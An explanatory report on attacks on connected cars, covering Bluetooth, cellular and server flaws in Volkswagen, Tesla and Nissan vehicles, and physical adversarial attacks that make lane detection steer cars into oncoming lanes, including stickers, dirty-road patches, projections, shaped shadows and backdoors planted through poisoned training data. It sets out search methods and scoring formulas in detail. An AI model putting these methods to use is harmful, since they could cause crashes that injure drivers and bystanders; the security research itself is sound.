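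According to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen*, researchers at PCA Cyber Security in Budapest took over a Volkswagen ID.4's systems using a Bluetooth flaw, an administrator account without a password and two other flaws. They operated the heating, wipers and sunroof, tracked the car's location, recorded a conversation on board and read messages on a connected phone. Their findings, made public in 2026, did not include control of the steering or brakes. An attacker would have to be within Bluetooth range and trick someone into accepting the pairing. Volkswagen said the safety of its customers and vehicles was never at risk.

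Carmakers gave a similar assurance in 2025 about PerfektBlue, a set of flaws in Bluetooth software that several of them buy from the supplier OpenSynergy. BeyondMachines reports that Volkswagen said steering, brakes and engine controls were protected on separate systems. Volkswagen also said an attack required the attacker to be within 5 to 7 metres, the ignition to be on, the system to be in pairing mode and the user to approve the connection. heise online's *PerfektBlue* called this separation claim questionable, since known attacks on cars have often started in the infotainment system and continued over the CAN bus.

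The Leaf supports heise's doubt because its gateway passed the command to turn the wheel to the driver assistance unit, even though that unit was also a separate computer on a separate network. This doesn't show that Volkswagen's gateway has the same weakness. The ID.4 researchers' results are compatible with Volkswagen's account, but a list of the functions they controlled can't show that nobody could have controlled more.

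*All Security Advisories*, a collection by the automotive security group ASRG, includes a Bluetooth attack on an infotainment system in many Volkswagen and Skoda models. As in the Leaf, the attacker needs Bluetooth access only once and can then control infotainment functions over the internet through DNS. More than 1.4 million affected cars were sold in 2022 alone, but an attacker would have to get close to each one first.

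### A false base station without a break-in

Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025), in *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, studied what an attacker can do to a Tesla's cellular connection without running any code in the car. They put a 2024 Model 3 and a Cybertruck in a tent that blocked outside radio signals, then set up a false base station that imitated the cars' mobile operator.

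The car connected to the false station in 39 of 40 attempts across four power levels. The station did not have the operator's secret keys, so it could not provide normal service, but the car stayed with it. The car did not return to the genuine network during 15 minutes of observation, or within 10 minutes after the researchers switched the false station off. Only a manual restart restored the connection. Until then, the car could not reach Tesla's services for software updates, remote unlocking or location tracking, and the screen showed no warning.

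The false station also obtained an identifier that would let someone track the car. The researchers sent the car text messages, which it accepted without showing them to the driver, but did not test whether a malicious message could do damage. However, the car refused to connect without integrity protection, which prevents others from altering the signalling between car and network.

Bitsikas and colleagues did not try to reach the steering or brakes, and they acknowledge that the core driving functions may not depend on a cellular connection. An attacker would need to stay near the car, which is easier in a parking garage than on a road. Their work is relevant to takeover mainly because blocking the connection can keep a car from receiving a security update.

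This study is easy to confuse with Synacktiv's cellular attack, because both used a false base station and cars with the same model of modem. Synacktiv exploited programming errors to take control of the modem and the infotainment system, whereas the Northeastern team sent only signals that the cellular standard allows and did not take control of either system. The tyre sensor flaw is unrelated to both, since it involves Bluetooth. Its catalogue number dates from 2025, the year of the Northeastern paper, but Synacktiv demonstrated the flaw in March 2024.

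### One server, many cars

All the attacks so far require the attacker to approach each car at least once. A flaw in a manufacturer's online services can remove that requirement. When an owner taps "unlock" in a phone app, the request typically goes to the manufacturer's server, which checks who is asking and which car that person may control. The server then sends the command to the car over the cellular network. The car can check that the command comes from the manufacturer, but it relies on the server to check that the request came from the owner.

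An attacker who gets past the server's check can therefore send commands to any car connected to the service. Each car receives a genuine command through the normal channel, so the attacker does not need a flaw in the car or radio equipment near it, and can automate the process for thousands of vehicles. Code signing does not prevent this because the attacker does not change any software.

Cybernews reports that in 2026 researchers bypassed the firewalls of two major carmakers, which they did not name, and used a default password to track, unlock and start connected cars remotely. *Volkswagen's Connected Car App Flaws Allow Brute Force Attacks, Expose Owner PII* (Apostol) describes an earlier flaw that affected only data. To connect a used car, the My Volkswagen app asked for the car's identification number and a four-digit code sent to the previous owner. The app let an attacker try all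 10,000 possible codes one after another, and the correct code exposed the owner's details and the car's service history.

Neither case involved steering. An attacker who controls such a service can only request the functions it offers, which here were tracking, unlocking and starting a car. Update servers could be more dangerous because they deliver the software that controls steering. Code signing does help here, since a car that checks signatures properly will reject altered software unless the attacker also has the manufacturer's signing key. A server break-in is the most plausible way to affect a whole fleet, but the published cases don't show that it could let an attacker steer the cars.

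### How quickly manufacturers fix the flaws

*Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), which analyzes records from 2018 to September 2024, argues that manufacturers must repair software flaws in cars they have already sold, as well as look for flaws during development. How long they take to repair these cars varies enormously.

| Flaw | Reported to the company | Fix | Source |
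|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla tyre sensor flaw | 28 March 2024 | Firmware 2024.14, probably in April 2024 | Zero Day Initiative |
| Nissan Leaf attack | 2 August 2023 | Nissan was planning measures in January 2024; the researchers give no date for a fix | Evdokimov and Motspan |
| Volkswagen ID.4 flaws | 2025 | Updates still rolling out about 18 months later | Cybernews |
| My Volkswagen app | Late November 2024 | Complete by May 2025 | Apostol |
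| Online services of two carmakers | 2026 | About two hours later | Cybernews |

The April date for Tesla assumes that its version numbers give the year and week. Berard and colleagues also say that Tesla released the fix quickly. The two-hour repair shows that central control can also speed up repairs. A company that corrects its own server protects every connected car at once, whereas a flaw in the cars themselves requires an update for each model, which must then be installed in each vehicle.

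Relying on suppliers adds to the delay. According to BeyondMachines, OpenSynergy confirmed the PerfektBlue flaws in June 2024 and sent its customers patches that September, but many carmakers had still not passed them on in 2025, and at least one had only recently learned of the problem.

The number of flaws to fix is growing too. Cybernews cites a PCA report that counted 345 new automotive vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, 30% more than in the first. High-severity cases rose from 75 to 161. The count depends partly on how many people are looking for flaws, and PCA sells security services. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws could help an attacker reach the steering. Danila Parnishchev, PCA's head of security assessment, said, without giving figures, that AI was speeding up the discovery of bugs and that carmakers had to respond faster.

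A quick response would have mattered most for the Leaf, but its case shows how responsibility can become unclear when several companies are involved. Evdokimov and Motspan describe four months of emails with Nissan about how serious the findings were. Nissan confirmed the flaws in January 2024, after receiving a video of the full attack. The researchers contacted Bosch, which made the infotainment unit, in September 2024, and its security team replied that Nissan had not told them about the flaws. The Bluetooth software came from a third company, Alps Alpine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32062* (2026), a public record of one of the Bluetooth flaws, appeared in February 2026, two and a half years after the first report to Nissan.

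## How did stickers lead a Tesla towards the oncoming lane?

Fixing security flaws does not protect a car from stickers on the road. Tencent Keen Security Lab tested such stickers on a Model S running software version 2018.6.1, the same version on which the lab steered with a gamepad. The lab first tried its methods on a simpler function, the automatic windscreen wipers.

### Setting off the wipers

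Conventional automatic wipers use an optical sensor that measures reflected light, which weakens when raindrops land on the windscreen. Tesla instead filmed the windscreen with a fisheye camera and used a separate neural network to turn each image into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the glass is to be wet. If this rain score is high enough, the wipers start. The lab started with the wipers because they involve no object tracking or route planning.

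The researchers had root access to the Autopilot computer in their own car, so they could swap the camera image for one of theirs just before it reached the network, then read the score. They first tried estimating the gradient and training a substitute network, but both black-box methods need a great many trials. Each trial took at least a second because they had to upload the image to the car and wait for the result.

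They settled on particle swarm optimization, a search method that needs only a score for each attempt. It started with 50 random noise patterns. The car scored the windscreen image with each pattern added. Each pattern then shifted towards both its own best version so far and the best version any of the 50 had reached. The car scored the new patterns, and the cycle repeated. The search covers many directions at first and gradually concentrates around the most successful pattern.

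One such search raised the rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, far above the lab's example threshold of 0.25. The researchers could hardly see a difference between the two images. When they uploaded the altered image with the automatic setting on, the wipers started.

This noise covered the whole image, which would be impossible in a real scene. Confining it to a small patch lowered the score but kept it above the threshold. The researchers found the patch's shape and brightness too hard to reproduce in front of a real camera, so they ran the search through the camera itself. A television showed a pattern, the car filmed and scored it, and the search adjusted the next pattern. Scattered black and white dots barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a computer-graphics texture that can resemble water or stone, had the same effect as sprinkling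 water on the windscreen.

Tesla replied that the television had stood directly in front of the windscreen, and that this was not a situation drivers would face or a safety issue. It added that the automatic setting was still a beta feature and that drivers could control the wipers manually. The lab suggested that an attacker could use a roadside screen or the advertising displays in the rear windows of Chinese taxis, but reported testing neither. The trial showed that the search worked on a commercial network whose internals were hidden, and that its results could still work when captured through a real lens.

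### Erasing one line and adding another

The researchers first tried to make the lane detection system miss a real line. They ruled out covering the line or blinding the camera, since any camera would fail under those conditions. As before, they fed altered images to the car and checked the output, which this time was an image with likely lane lines marked by the network. They mainly changed the line and its surroundings because most of the image doesn't affect the output.

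Strong noise over the left line hid it from the detector, but weaker noise barely affected detection. Patches around the line also hid it. When the researchers placed patches in the same arrangement on real ground, the car's central display showed only the right line. Although this was the smallest change they had made, they thought a driver would notice it. They concluded that unobtrusive markings were unlikely to disable lane detection in a moving Tesla.

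The fake-lane attack needed much smaller changes. When the researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, the detector identified a lane with high confidence. They then stuck small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop, and let the car cross under Autosteer.

The car mistook the stickers for a continuation of the line on its right and followed them to the left. Halfway across, it detected the centre line of the road ahead, which should have been on its left. It mistook that for its right-hand line too and entered the oncoming lane. Lane centering steers for the middle of the lane, so a false line on one side is enough to change where the car steers. The lab found that the car's driving decision depended only on the lane lines its cameras detected. The lab did not report the car's speed, the number of attempts or how many failed.

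The researchers used root access to their own car to study the detector's output. However, Tencent Keen Security Lab stated that neither the lane attack nor the wiper attack requires breaking into the target vehicle.

### Robust to damage, sensitive to fragments

Tesla's system kept detecting a real lane line despite serious interference, but it also detected three small squares as a line. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many images of broken and partly covered lines so that it would cope with worn roads. A network trained this way learns to detect a whole line from pieces. It can therefore still detect a damaged line, but it may also detect a line where there are only a few marks on bare ground.

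This explanation fits both results, but the lab did not test it. The lab had no access to Tesla's training images and could not retrain the network without the broken lines to see whether the false lane disappeared. The intersection may also have contributed, since it had no painted lines to conflict with the stickers.

Drawn lines mislead other lane detectors too. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, adapted the attack to four publicly available detectors. Their program drew one line onto images of real roads and searched for the start, end and width that misled each detector most. The detectors correctly located between 72% and 94% of the sampled points on the lane lines without the added line, and between 58% and 78% with it. One detector classifies the image pixel by pixel, as Tesla's did, and its accuracy dropped from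 89% to 72%. Tesla's choice of training images therefore can't be the only reason that drawn lines mislead lane detectors.

Sato and Chen judged drawn lines less effective than large printed patches on the road, but considered the weakness to lines more serious because a line is easier to put down. In their results, the patches reduced accuracy more when the attacker knew the detector's internals, but the drawn line reduced it more for three of the four detectors when the attacker could see only inputs and outputs.

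### Searching for the faintest marking

The 2019 report did not explain how an attacker would choose the stickers. Finding an arrangement that worked by trial and error on the road would take a great deal of work. In August 2021, *Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues at Keen Security Lab and two universities, presented an automated search. The team used the same model of car with the same 2018 software, so its results do not show whether Tesla's later software had the same weakness.

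The researchers first had to find where the Autopilot computer's graphics chip stored the camera image and the resulting lane picture. They did this by modifying the vision program and watching it run, which requires root access. They also covered the three front cameras in different combinations and found that lane detection used only the main one.

They described each marking by eight numbers: its length and width, three distances that fix its position, its added brightness, its angle and the number of copies. Most of these are physical measurements, so the team could reproduce a successful marking on the ground. To draw it correctly in the camera image, they used the pinhole camera model:

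*u* = *F*ₓ · *X* / *Z* + *c*ₓ

*v* = *c*ᵧ − *F*ᵧ · *Y* / *Z*

Here *X* is a point's sideways distance from the camera, *Y* is its height relative to the camera and *Z* is its distance ahead. The matching pixel is in column *u* and row *v*. The centre of the image is at (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ), and *F*ₓ and *F*ᵧ are the focal length of the lens in pixels. Dividing by *Z* makes distant objects smaller in the image. If *F*ₓ were 1,000, a stripe 10 cm wide would cover 10 pixels at 10 metres and 5 pixels at 20 metres. The researchers corrected the image for lens distortion, then brightened the pixels where the marking would be, because lane paint is brighter than the road.

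A useful marking has to produce a clear false lane and also escape the driver's notice. Jing and colleagues combined the two aims in one score:

*S*(*x*) = *V*_lane(*x*) / *V*_perturb(*x*)

Here, *x* is the set of eight numbers that describe the marking. *V*_lane measures how strongly the detector responds to the false lane, and is the sum of the values of all lane pixels in the detector's output, where a higher value means more confidence. *V*_perturb measures how visible the marking is, and is the sum of the brightness (on a scale from 0 to 255) added to each pixel of the marking. If the marking produces no lane, *S* is zero.

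Two markings with invented numbers show how the score ranks them:

| | Marking A | Marking B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the marking | 300 | 2,000 |
| Brightness added to each pixel | 10 | 20 |
| *V*_perturb | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| *V*_lane | 900,000 | 2,000,000 |
| *S* | 300 | 50 |

Marking B creates the stronger false lane, but A scores six times as high because it changes so little of the image. A high score therefore does not mean the car is more likely to follow the false lane. The sum of added brightness also may not match what a driver would notice. The researchers called their markings nearly invisible but reported no test in which drivers looked for them.

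### Comparing the search methods

The team compared five ways of finding the marking with the highest score. Each worked with 30 candidate markings over 30 rounds.

| Method | How it looks for a better marking | Do candidates share information? |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm optimization | Moves each candidate towards its own best result and the group's best | Yes |
| Beetle antennae search | Compares two points on opposite sides of a candidate and moves towards the better one | No |
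| Beetle swarm optimization | Combines the two methods above | Yes |
| Artificial bee colony | Tries random changes near good candidates and abandons those that stop improving | Yes |
| Simulated annealing | Tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less often as the search goes on | No |

Particle swarm optimization, the method used in the wiper trial, found the marking with the highest score, and its ten best markings had the highest average score. The artificial bee colony algorithm converged faster, but its scores were much lower.

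A simpler method is to start with a large stripe and shrink it until the detector no longer responds. Jing and colleagues tried this with a stripe 20 cm wide and 3 metres long, which scored 24. They adjusted the width first, then the length and finally the distance from the car, and reached a score of 369 after 1,262 evaluations by the detector. The swarm search reached 450 after 87 evaluations. It could change all three values together, whereas the shrinking method fixed the best width before trying other lengths or distances.

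The researchers then searched for the best single marking in five camera images where the detector had reported no lane on the relevant side.

| Scene | Best marking (width × length) | Brightness added (0–255) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground, no other objects in view | 1 × 117 cm | 12 | 579 |
| Clean, bright ground, other objects in view | 5 × 59 cm | 28 | 177 |
| Clean, dark ground, other objects in view | 3 × 72 cm | 12 | 315 |
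| Underground garage with clean, dark ground, no other objects in view | 1 × 133 cm | 7 | 563 |
| Dirty, bright ground, other objects in view | 1 × 83 cm | 25 | 108 |

All five markings were long and narrow, and three were only a centimetre wide. The team attributed the two highest scores to clean ground, but the second and third scenes also had clean ground and scored much lower. Only the two best scenes had no other objects in view. The second and third images show the same place in different light, and the darker one scored almost twice as high. Five images are too few to separate these influences, but they show that the false lane did not depend on one favourable scene.

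In a separate test on the first image, the researchers varied the number of copies from one to five and turned the markings to different angles. The number of copies made little difference to the score, but turning the markings further from the car's direction of travel generally lowered it.

### Testing the stickers on the road

For the first road test, the researchers ran the search on an image of the test site and cut white stickers to match the result. One version was a single strip 1.5 metres long and 1 cm wide. The other was two strips, each 40 cm long and 1 cm wide. While driving towards the stickers, the team recorded 60 frames of the detector's output.

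The detector reported a false lane with both versions, in bright and in dark surroundings. With two strips, the lane was clearer in the dark for most of the approach. Straight strips produced a stronger lane than angled ones, as they had in the images. The detector registered the single strip from further away than the pair.

These stickers were more visible than the markings in the computer search. The researchers could not precisely control the added brightness on a real road, so they chose white material, which stands out more against the ground. The markings that scored highly in the five scenes changed the brightness by 7 to 28 steps out of 255, and a white sticker may well change it by more. The road test confirms that a strip 1 cm wide can create a false lane, but it did not test whether a marking as faint as the computed ones would.

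In the second test, the researchers checked whether the car would follow the false lane. They chose a crossroads where the lines disappear in front of the car, ran the search for that scene and put down the stickers. They then switched on Autosteer and did not intervene. Before the crossing, the car drove on the correct side and recognized the centre line on its left. At the crossing, it detected the false lane and swerved left. It ended up 5.1 metres off course, more than two and a half times its width, and continued in the oncoming lane with the centre line now on its right. Its average speed was above 40 km/h.

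This is stronger evidence than the 2019 test because it includes the car's speed, a measured deviation and recordings of the detector's output at each stage. However, Jing and colleagues describe a single successful drive and give no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on this car at this kind of crossing, but not how reliably.

### Tesla's reply and other objections

In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla said the researchers had produced the lane result by changing the road around the car. It called the attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be prepared to do so. According to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, the report did not qualify for an award under Tesla's bug bounty programme, though a spokesperson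 praised the "extraordinary amount of time, effort and skill" behind it. Elon Musk publicly called it "Solid work by Keen, as usual" (The Register, 2019).

Tesla responded similarly to the 2021 findings. It confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the markings could change the car's behaviour under Autosteer, and stressed that the driver must pay full attention. It did not mention any plan to fix the weakness.

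Tesla's argument depends on the driver noticing the swerve and correcting it in time, which neither study tested. Jing and colleagues calculated that the car moved 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, and they allow at least 1.2 seconds for a driver to react. Their figure of 0.918 seconds is hard to accept, because a car that starts out straight would have to accelerate sideways at about 12 m/s², more than the acceleration of gravity, to cover that distance. They seem to have assumed that the car was already travelling diagonally, which leaves out the time it needs to turn.

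Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School, sided with Tesla in a FreightWaves article. He compared the stickers to a booby trap and said they exposed neither a software bug nor a hardware limitation. The comparison fits the attacker's intent, but a human driver could cross the stickers unharmed. Tencent Keen Security Lab argued that a car should recognize and ignore a detected lane that leads into oncoming traffic.

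*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), which proposes creating false lines with sunlight instead of stickers, questions how practical the sticker attack is, because the attacker must reverse engineer Tesla's software, repeat the search for each location and mark a public road illegally. The repeated search is probably the smallest obstacle, since the swarm needed only 87 evaluations in the comparison with shrinking. Reverse engineering takes far more skill, but an attacker can do it in private on their own car and may not have to repeat it until the software changes. The Berlin researchers' voltage attack provides the necessary root access on newer hardware too.

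Sato and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the 2019 test. The stickers worked on a stretch of road without lane lines, but lane centering is designed for roads that have them. They also criticized the lab for not generating the stickers systematically. The automated search addresses this second criticism, but the first still applies because the 2021 team also misled the car at a crossing where the painted lines had stopped.

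## Can lane detection be misled on properly marked roads?

Researchers have misled lane detection on marked roads too. They needed a much larger change to the scene than a few stickers, and most of their evidence comes from recorded drives and simulations rather than from cars on the road.

Real lane lines make it harder for a false line to mislead lane detection. Sato and colleagues measured this effect by adding solid white lines, 10 cm wide, to recorded images of marked roads. They tried many possible lines for each scene and counted only the most effective one. When the line had to fit within 12 metres of road, it caused the simulated car to leave its lane in only 2.5% of scenes. With 36 metres available, the best line succeeded in 54% of scenes. Tencent Keen Security Lab's stickers had covered less than 5 metres.

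Because the steering changes only gradually, the attacker also needs something that keeps misleading the detector as the car moves, while the real lines stay in view.

### A patch that looks like dirt

Sato and colleagues designed the Dirty Road Patch to mislead lane detection on properly marked roads. Because road crews repair cracks with adhesive patches and roads are often stained, they imagined an attacker who prints a pattern of whitish stains on such a patch and lays it while posing as a road worker.

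This white-box attack requires full knowledge of the victim's lane centering system, a camera recording of the target road, and the car's wheelbase and steering ratio, which manufacturers publish. The victim is assumed to drive at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time. For a car of width *C* in the middle of a lane of width *L*, the distance to the edge is

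(*L* − *C*) / 2

The reference car, a Toyota RAV4, is about 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors. When centred, it has 0.735 metres on each side in a 3.6-metre highway lane and 0.285 metres in a 2.7-metre local lane. "Success" therefore means that the side of the car touches the line, not that the whole car is in the next lane.

Several design rules keep the patch inconspicuous. Its base colour matches asphalt, and the program that designs it may only lighten it in shades of grey, never to the brightness of lane paint. In the main tests, at least half of the patch had to stay plain. Where the patch covers a real lane line, the attacker reproduces the line on top so that human drivers can still see where the lane is. However, the patch is 5.4 metres wide, wider than a highway lane, and was up to 36 metres long in the main tests.

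*WIP*, a 2021 workshop paper by Sato, Shen and colleagues, describes an online survey of 100 people with driving experience. Participants viewed images of the road from the driver's seat and decided whether they would take over from the lane centering system. For the two fainter patterns on the patch, fewer than 15% would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, about the same share as for a clean patch. Even for the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% would have taken over one second before the car would leave its lane. The survey included only people who trusted the system on the same road without a patch, and it measured what they thought of the patch, not how they would react to a swerve.

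### Each steering error changes the next image

A program that designs such a patch must account for what the camera will record as the car approaches, which depends on the patch itself. If the patch makes the car steer left in one frame, the next frame shows the road from further left and at a different angle, and a pattern designed for the original view may no longer work. The program has to try thousands of versions of the pattern, so the attacker can't drive the road again for each one.

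Sato and colleagues solved this with a vehicle motion model, a set of equations that predicts a car's path from its speed and steering. They used the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel in the middle of the axle. The model turns one ordinary recording into the drive that would have happened with the patch on the road:

1. The program converts the recorded frames into views from above and draws the patch at the same spot on the road in each one.
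2. It converts the first frame back into the camera's view and runs it through OpenPilot, which returns a steering angle.
3. The motion model calculates where this angle would take the car by the next frame.
4. The program compares that position with the car's position in the recording, then shifts and rotates the next view from above to match the difference.
5. It converts this view back into the camera's view, runs it through OpenPilot and continues in the same way to the end of the recording.

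Shifting and rotating an image leaves gaps at its edges. These gaps do little harm because lane detection uses only an area around the centre of the frame.

The simulated drive also shows how errors of less than a millimetre can add up. If the steering keeps turning one way at its maximum rate, the car's sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of time. At 20 frames per second, 0.9 seconds is 18 frames, so the car can move up to 18³, or about 5,800, times as far sideways in that time as it does in the first frame. At 72 km/h, it moves at most 0.3 millimetres sideways in the first frame, so it can move more than a metre and a half in 18 frames.

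### Bending the predicted path

To improve the pattern, the program must calculate how lightening each part of the patch would affect the steering. It can calculate this gradient for the neural network, but generally not for the software that turns the detected lines into a steering angle. Sato and colleagues therefore targeted the car's planned path, an intermediate result. If the path bends left, the steering software will turn the car left.

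They measured the bend by adding up the slope of the path:

bend = Σₜ Σ_d ρₜ′(*d*)

Here ρₜ(*d*) is the sideways position of the path at distance *d* ahead of the car in frame *t*, and ρₜ′(*d*) is its slope there. A path that runs straight ahead has a slope of zero everywhere, so it adds nothing to the sum. A path that drifts 1 metre left over 20 metres has a slope of 0.05 and, with one point per metre, adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 in each frame. The program increases the sum to steer the car one way and decreases it to steer the other. A second term penalizes brightness, so the attacker can make the patch fainter by giving this term more weight.

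The calculated path is the average of two smooth curves, one fitted to the detected points on the left line and one to those on the right. An error in either line therefore moves the path by half the size of the error.

For each version of the patch, the program calculates the gradient in all frames and averages the results. It gives more weight to frames in which the patch fills more of the image, because otherwise the early frames, where the patch is small and far away, would dominate. The program then adjusts the pattern, applies the rules that keep it inconspicuous and simulates the drive again. It stops once the simulated car has moved far enough sideways. Adding small random errors to the car's position and some blurring keeps the pattern from depending on one exact path or a perfectly sharp image.

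### Results on recorded drives

The main results come from real camera recordings, but no car drove over a patch. Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips, half on highways and half on local roads, from recordings of people driving a RAV4 between San Jose and San Francisco. They tested each clip with one attack steering the car left and one steering it right, for a total of 80 scenarios. The program added the patch to the images, OpenPilot chose the steering, and the motion model calculated the car's path.

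The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, and the two brighter ones succeeded in all of them. In the successful cases, the car reached the edge of its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average.

The researchers also compared the patch with drawn lines and with an established method for making adversarial examples that work from different viewpoints. That method used the same measure of bending, but optimized the pattern for random shifts and rotations of a single frame instead of modelling the car's movement.

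| Length of road available | Dirty Road Patch | Patch optimized for a single frame | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Patches made using the motion model worked more often than those made without it, which worked only half the time even when they were 36 metres long.

Sato and colleagues used the same motion model to help design the patch and to judge whether it worked, which could make the results too favourable. To check this, they added random errors to the car's movement. The patch still worked in 95% of scenarios when the car was on average a metre away from the positions they had designed the patch for. Its success rate stayed at 88% or higher even when the car started close to the edge of its lane. The attack is therefore unlikely to depend on an exact path, although these tests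 still relied on the model to calculate how the car responded to steering.

An attacker would need to cover only part of the area. Sato, Shen and colleagues divided it into 15 pieces and used only those that mattered most. Eight pieces gave a success rate of 94%, and six gave 76%. They estimated from videos of ordinary adhesive patches that one or two people could lay a piece in 5 to 10 seconds. Their survey did not test whether drivers would find several separate pieces more suspicious than one.

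The attacker also needs to know which software the victim's car runs. Sato and colleagues designed patches for the lane detection networks in three versions of OpenPilot and succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios with each. A patch designed for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. The newest of the three dates from December 2019, so the results do not show whether current versions are vulnerable. The researchers could not test their patches on Tesla's or General Motors' systems, whose code is not public.

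### Printed patches, simulated crashes and a real car

Sato and colleagues had no private test track and could not legally or safely lay a patch on a public road, so they tested separate parts of the attack in three ways.

To test whether a printed patch still works when a real camera records it, the researchers built a paper road at 1:12 scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera device at it. They calculated that the patch would make OpenPilot request a steering angle of 23.4° to the left. The measured angle was 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. The angle stayed between about 20° and 25° to the left in 12 lighting conditions and between about 23° and 26° from 45 camera positions. However, the camera stood still in each measurement, and the brightest light was 1,210 lux, which is typical of an overcast day and just over 1% as bright as direct sunlight.

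The collisions with a barrier and a truck took place in a driving simulator, where OpenPilot steered a car at 105 km/h on a highway with a concrete barrier on the left, and at 72 km/h on a local road with an oncoming truck. With the patch, the car hit the barrier or the truck in every run, from all 18 starting positions. It reached the edge of its lane after 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without the patch, it strayed by less than 2 cm. The patch in these tests was 70 metres long, almost twice as long as the longest one in the recorded drives.

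The third test used a real Toyota Camry with OpenPilot, but no patch. While the car drove at about 45 km/h, the researchers replaced the output of its lane detector with false lines saved from the simulator. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten of these runs and in none of the ten runs without the false lines.

The Camry test examined whether other safety features would prevent a collision. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lines. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average less than half a second before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota had set the brake to respond only when a collision was almost certain. The boxes may also have been a poor test, since emergency brakes are mainly designed to recognize vehicles and pedestrians.

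There is therefore some evidence for each step of the attack. A printed patch can mislead a stationary camera, and false lane lines can make a real car steer into an obstacle. But nobody in these studies drove a real car over a real patch, so the success rates of 97.5% to 100% apply only to recorded drives.

### Projected lines, shadows and poisoned training data

Other researchers have looked for ways to mislead the detector without putting anything on the road surface. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected images (*Phantom of the ADAS*). *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* proposes shaping sunlight. Liao, Cao and colleagues altered a detector's training images (*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, 2025).

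| Means | What the attacker must do | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty Road Patch | Learn how the victim's system works, record the road, calculate a pattern and lay a large patch | While the patch is in place, on cars with the same or similar software |
| Projected lines | Bring a projector, on the ground or on a drone | When it is dark enough for the projection to show |
| Shaped sunlight | Put up a canopy or fence with openings on land beside the road | In direct sunlight, with the sun in a suitable position |
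| Poisoned training data | Alter some training images before the developer trains the detector, then place a chosen object near a road | Wherever a car with that detector passes the object |

Projection requires the least preparation. A projected line looks like a lane line, so the attacker does not need to study the detector. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which includes projected lane lines among its attacks, likewise states that they exploit what the model is designed to do rather than a weakness in it. Nassi and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at a few hundred dollars and note that a projection leaves no evidence.

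Researchers also tested projected lanes on a Tesla. According to Security Affairs, the lanes made a Model X with Autopilot's Hardware 2.5 computer cross a yellow line towards oncoming traffic. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* also reports that projections could make cars veer into oncoming lanes. Sato and Chen write that a drone projected the lanes at night, but they identify the car as a Model S.

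This evidence is important because it involves a commercial system, a real car and a road with a painted line, but it is limited. The accounts do not give the number of attempts, the car's speed or how far it crossed the line. Nassi and colleagues' summary of their work focuses on other results, such as a Tesla braking for a projected pedestrian. A driver might also notice the projected lines, which have to be bright enough for the camera to record.

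Shaped sunlight can look more natural. The attacker cuts slots in a canopy so that narrow strips of sunlight fall inside its shadow. The reason this can fool a detector is that a camera records only how much light reaches it from each spot:

brightness = light falling on the surface × share of light reflected

Suppose full sun provides 100 units of light and the shadow 20, and asphalt reflects 10% and lane paint 50%. Paint in the shadow then has a brightness of 20 × 0.5 = 10, and sunlit asphalt has a brightness of 100 × 0.1 = 10. In the image, a strip of sunlit asphalt therefore looks as bright as a painted line in the shade. According to *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, software that removes shadows makes the problem worse. It corrects dark stripes on the road but tends to keep bright areas inside a shadow.

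The researchers found strip shapes that misled all three of the publicly available detectors they tried, so an attacker may not need to know which detector a car uses. In a simulator, the strips made a car steered by OpenPilot miss a left turn or enter the oncoming lane in up to 100% of runs. The researchers also misled a camera device beside a miniature road. When they tested a real vehicle fitted with a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, it left its lane and hit a barrier. Unlike the tests of the Dirty Road Patch, this test combined a physical pattern with a moving car. In a separate test under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% of participants did not notice the strips.

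Location limits this attack more than technology does. It works best where a north-south road passes a property that faces east or west. The strips move with the sun, so a fixed canopy puts them in the right place for only part of the day, and they disappear when it is cloudy. The researchers describe the attack as a legal grey area because nobody touches the road, but the intent to cause a crash would surely matter to a court.

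An attacker can poison a lane detector's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen object. The attacker adds the object, such as an unusually coloured cone or a patch of mud, to a small part of the training images, for example 10%, and labels those images with false lane lines. The trained detector works normally until the object appears, and then it can output false lane lines even on a properly marked road. Ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor because their images do not contain the object.

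Han and colleagues described this kind of attack on lane detection in 2022. Liao and colleagues thought the objects in earlier versions were too conspicuous and ineffectively placed. Their method calculates where a change in the image affects the detector most, then uses an image generator to paint a natural-looking object there. They tried to make all the detected lines shift sideways, turn at an angle or disappear. Across four detectors, they report a success rate 10.87% higher on average than earlier methods.

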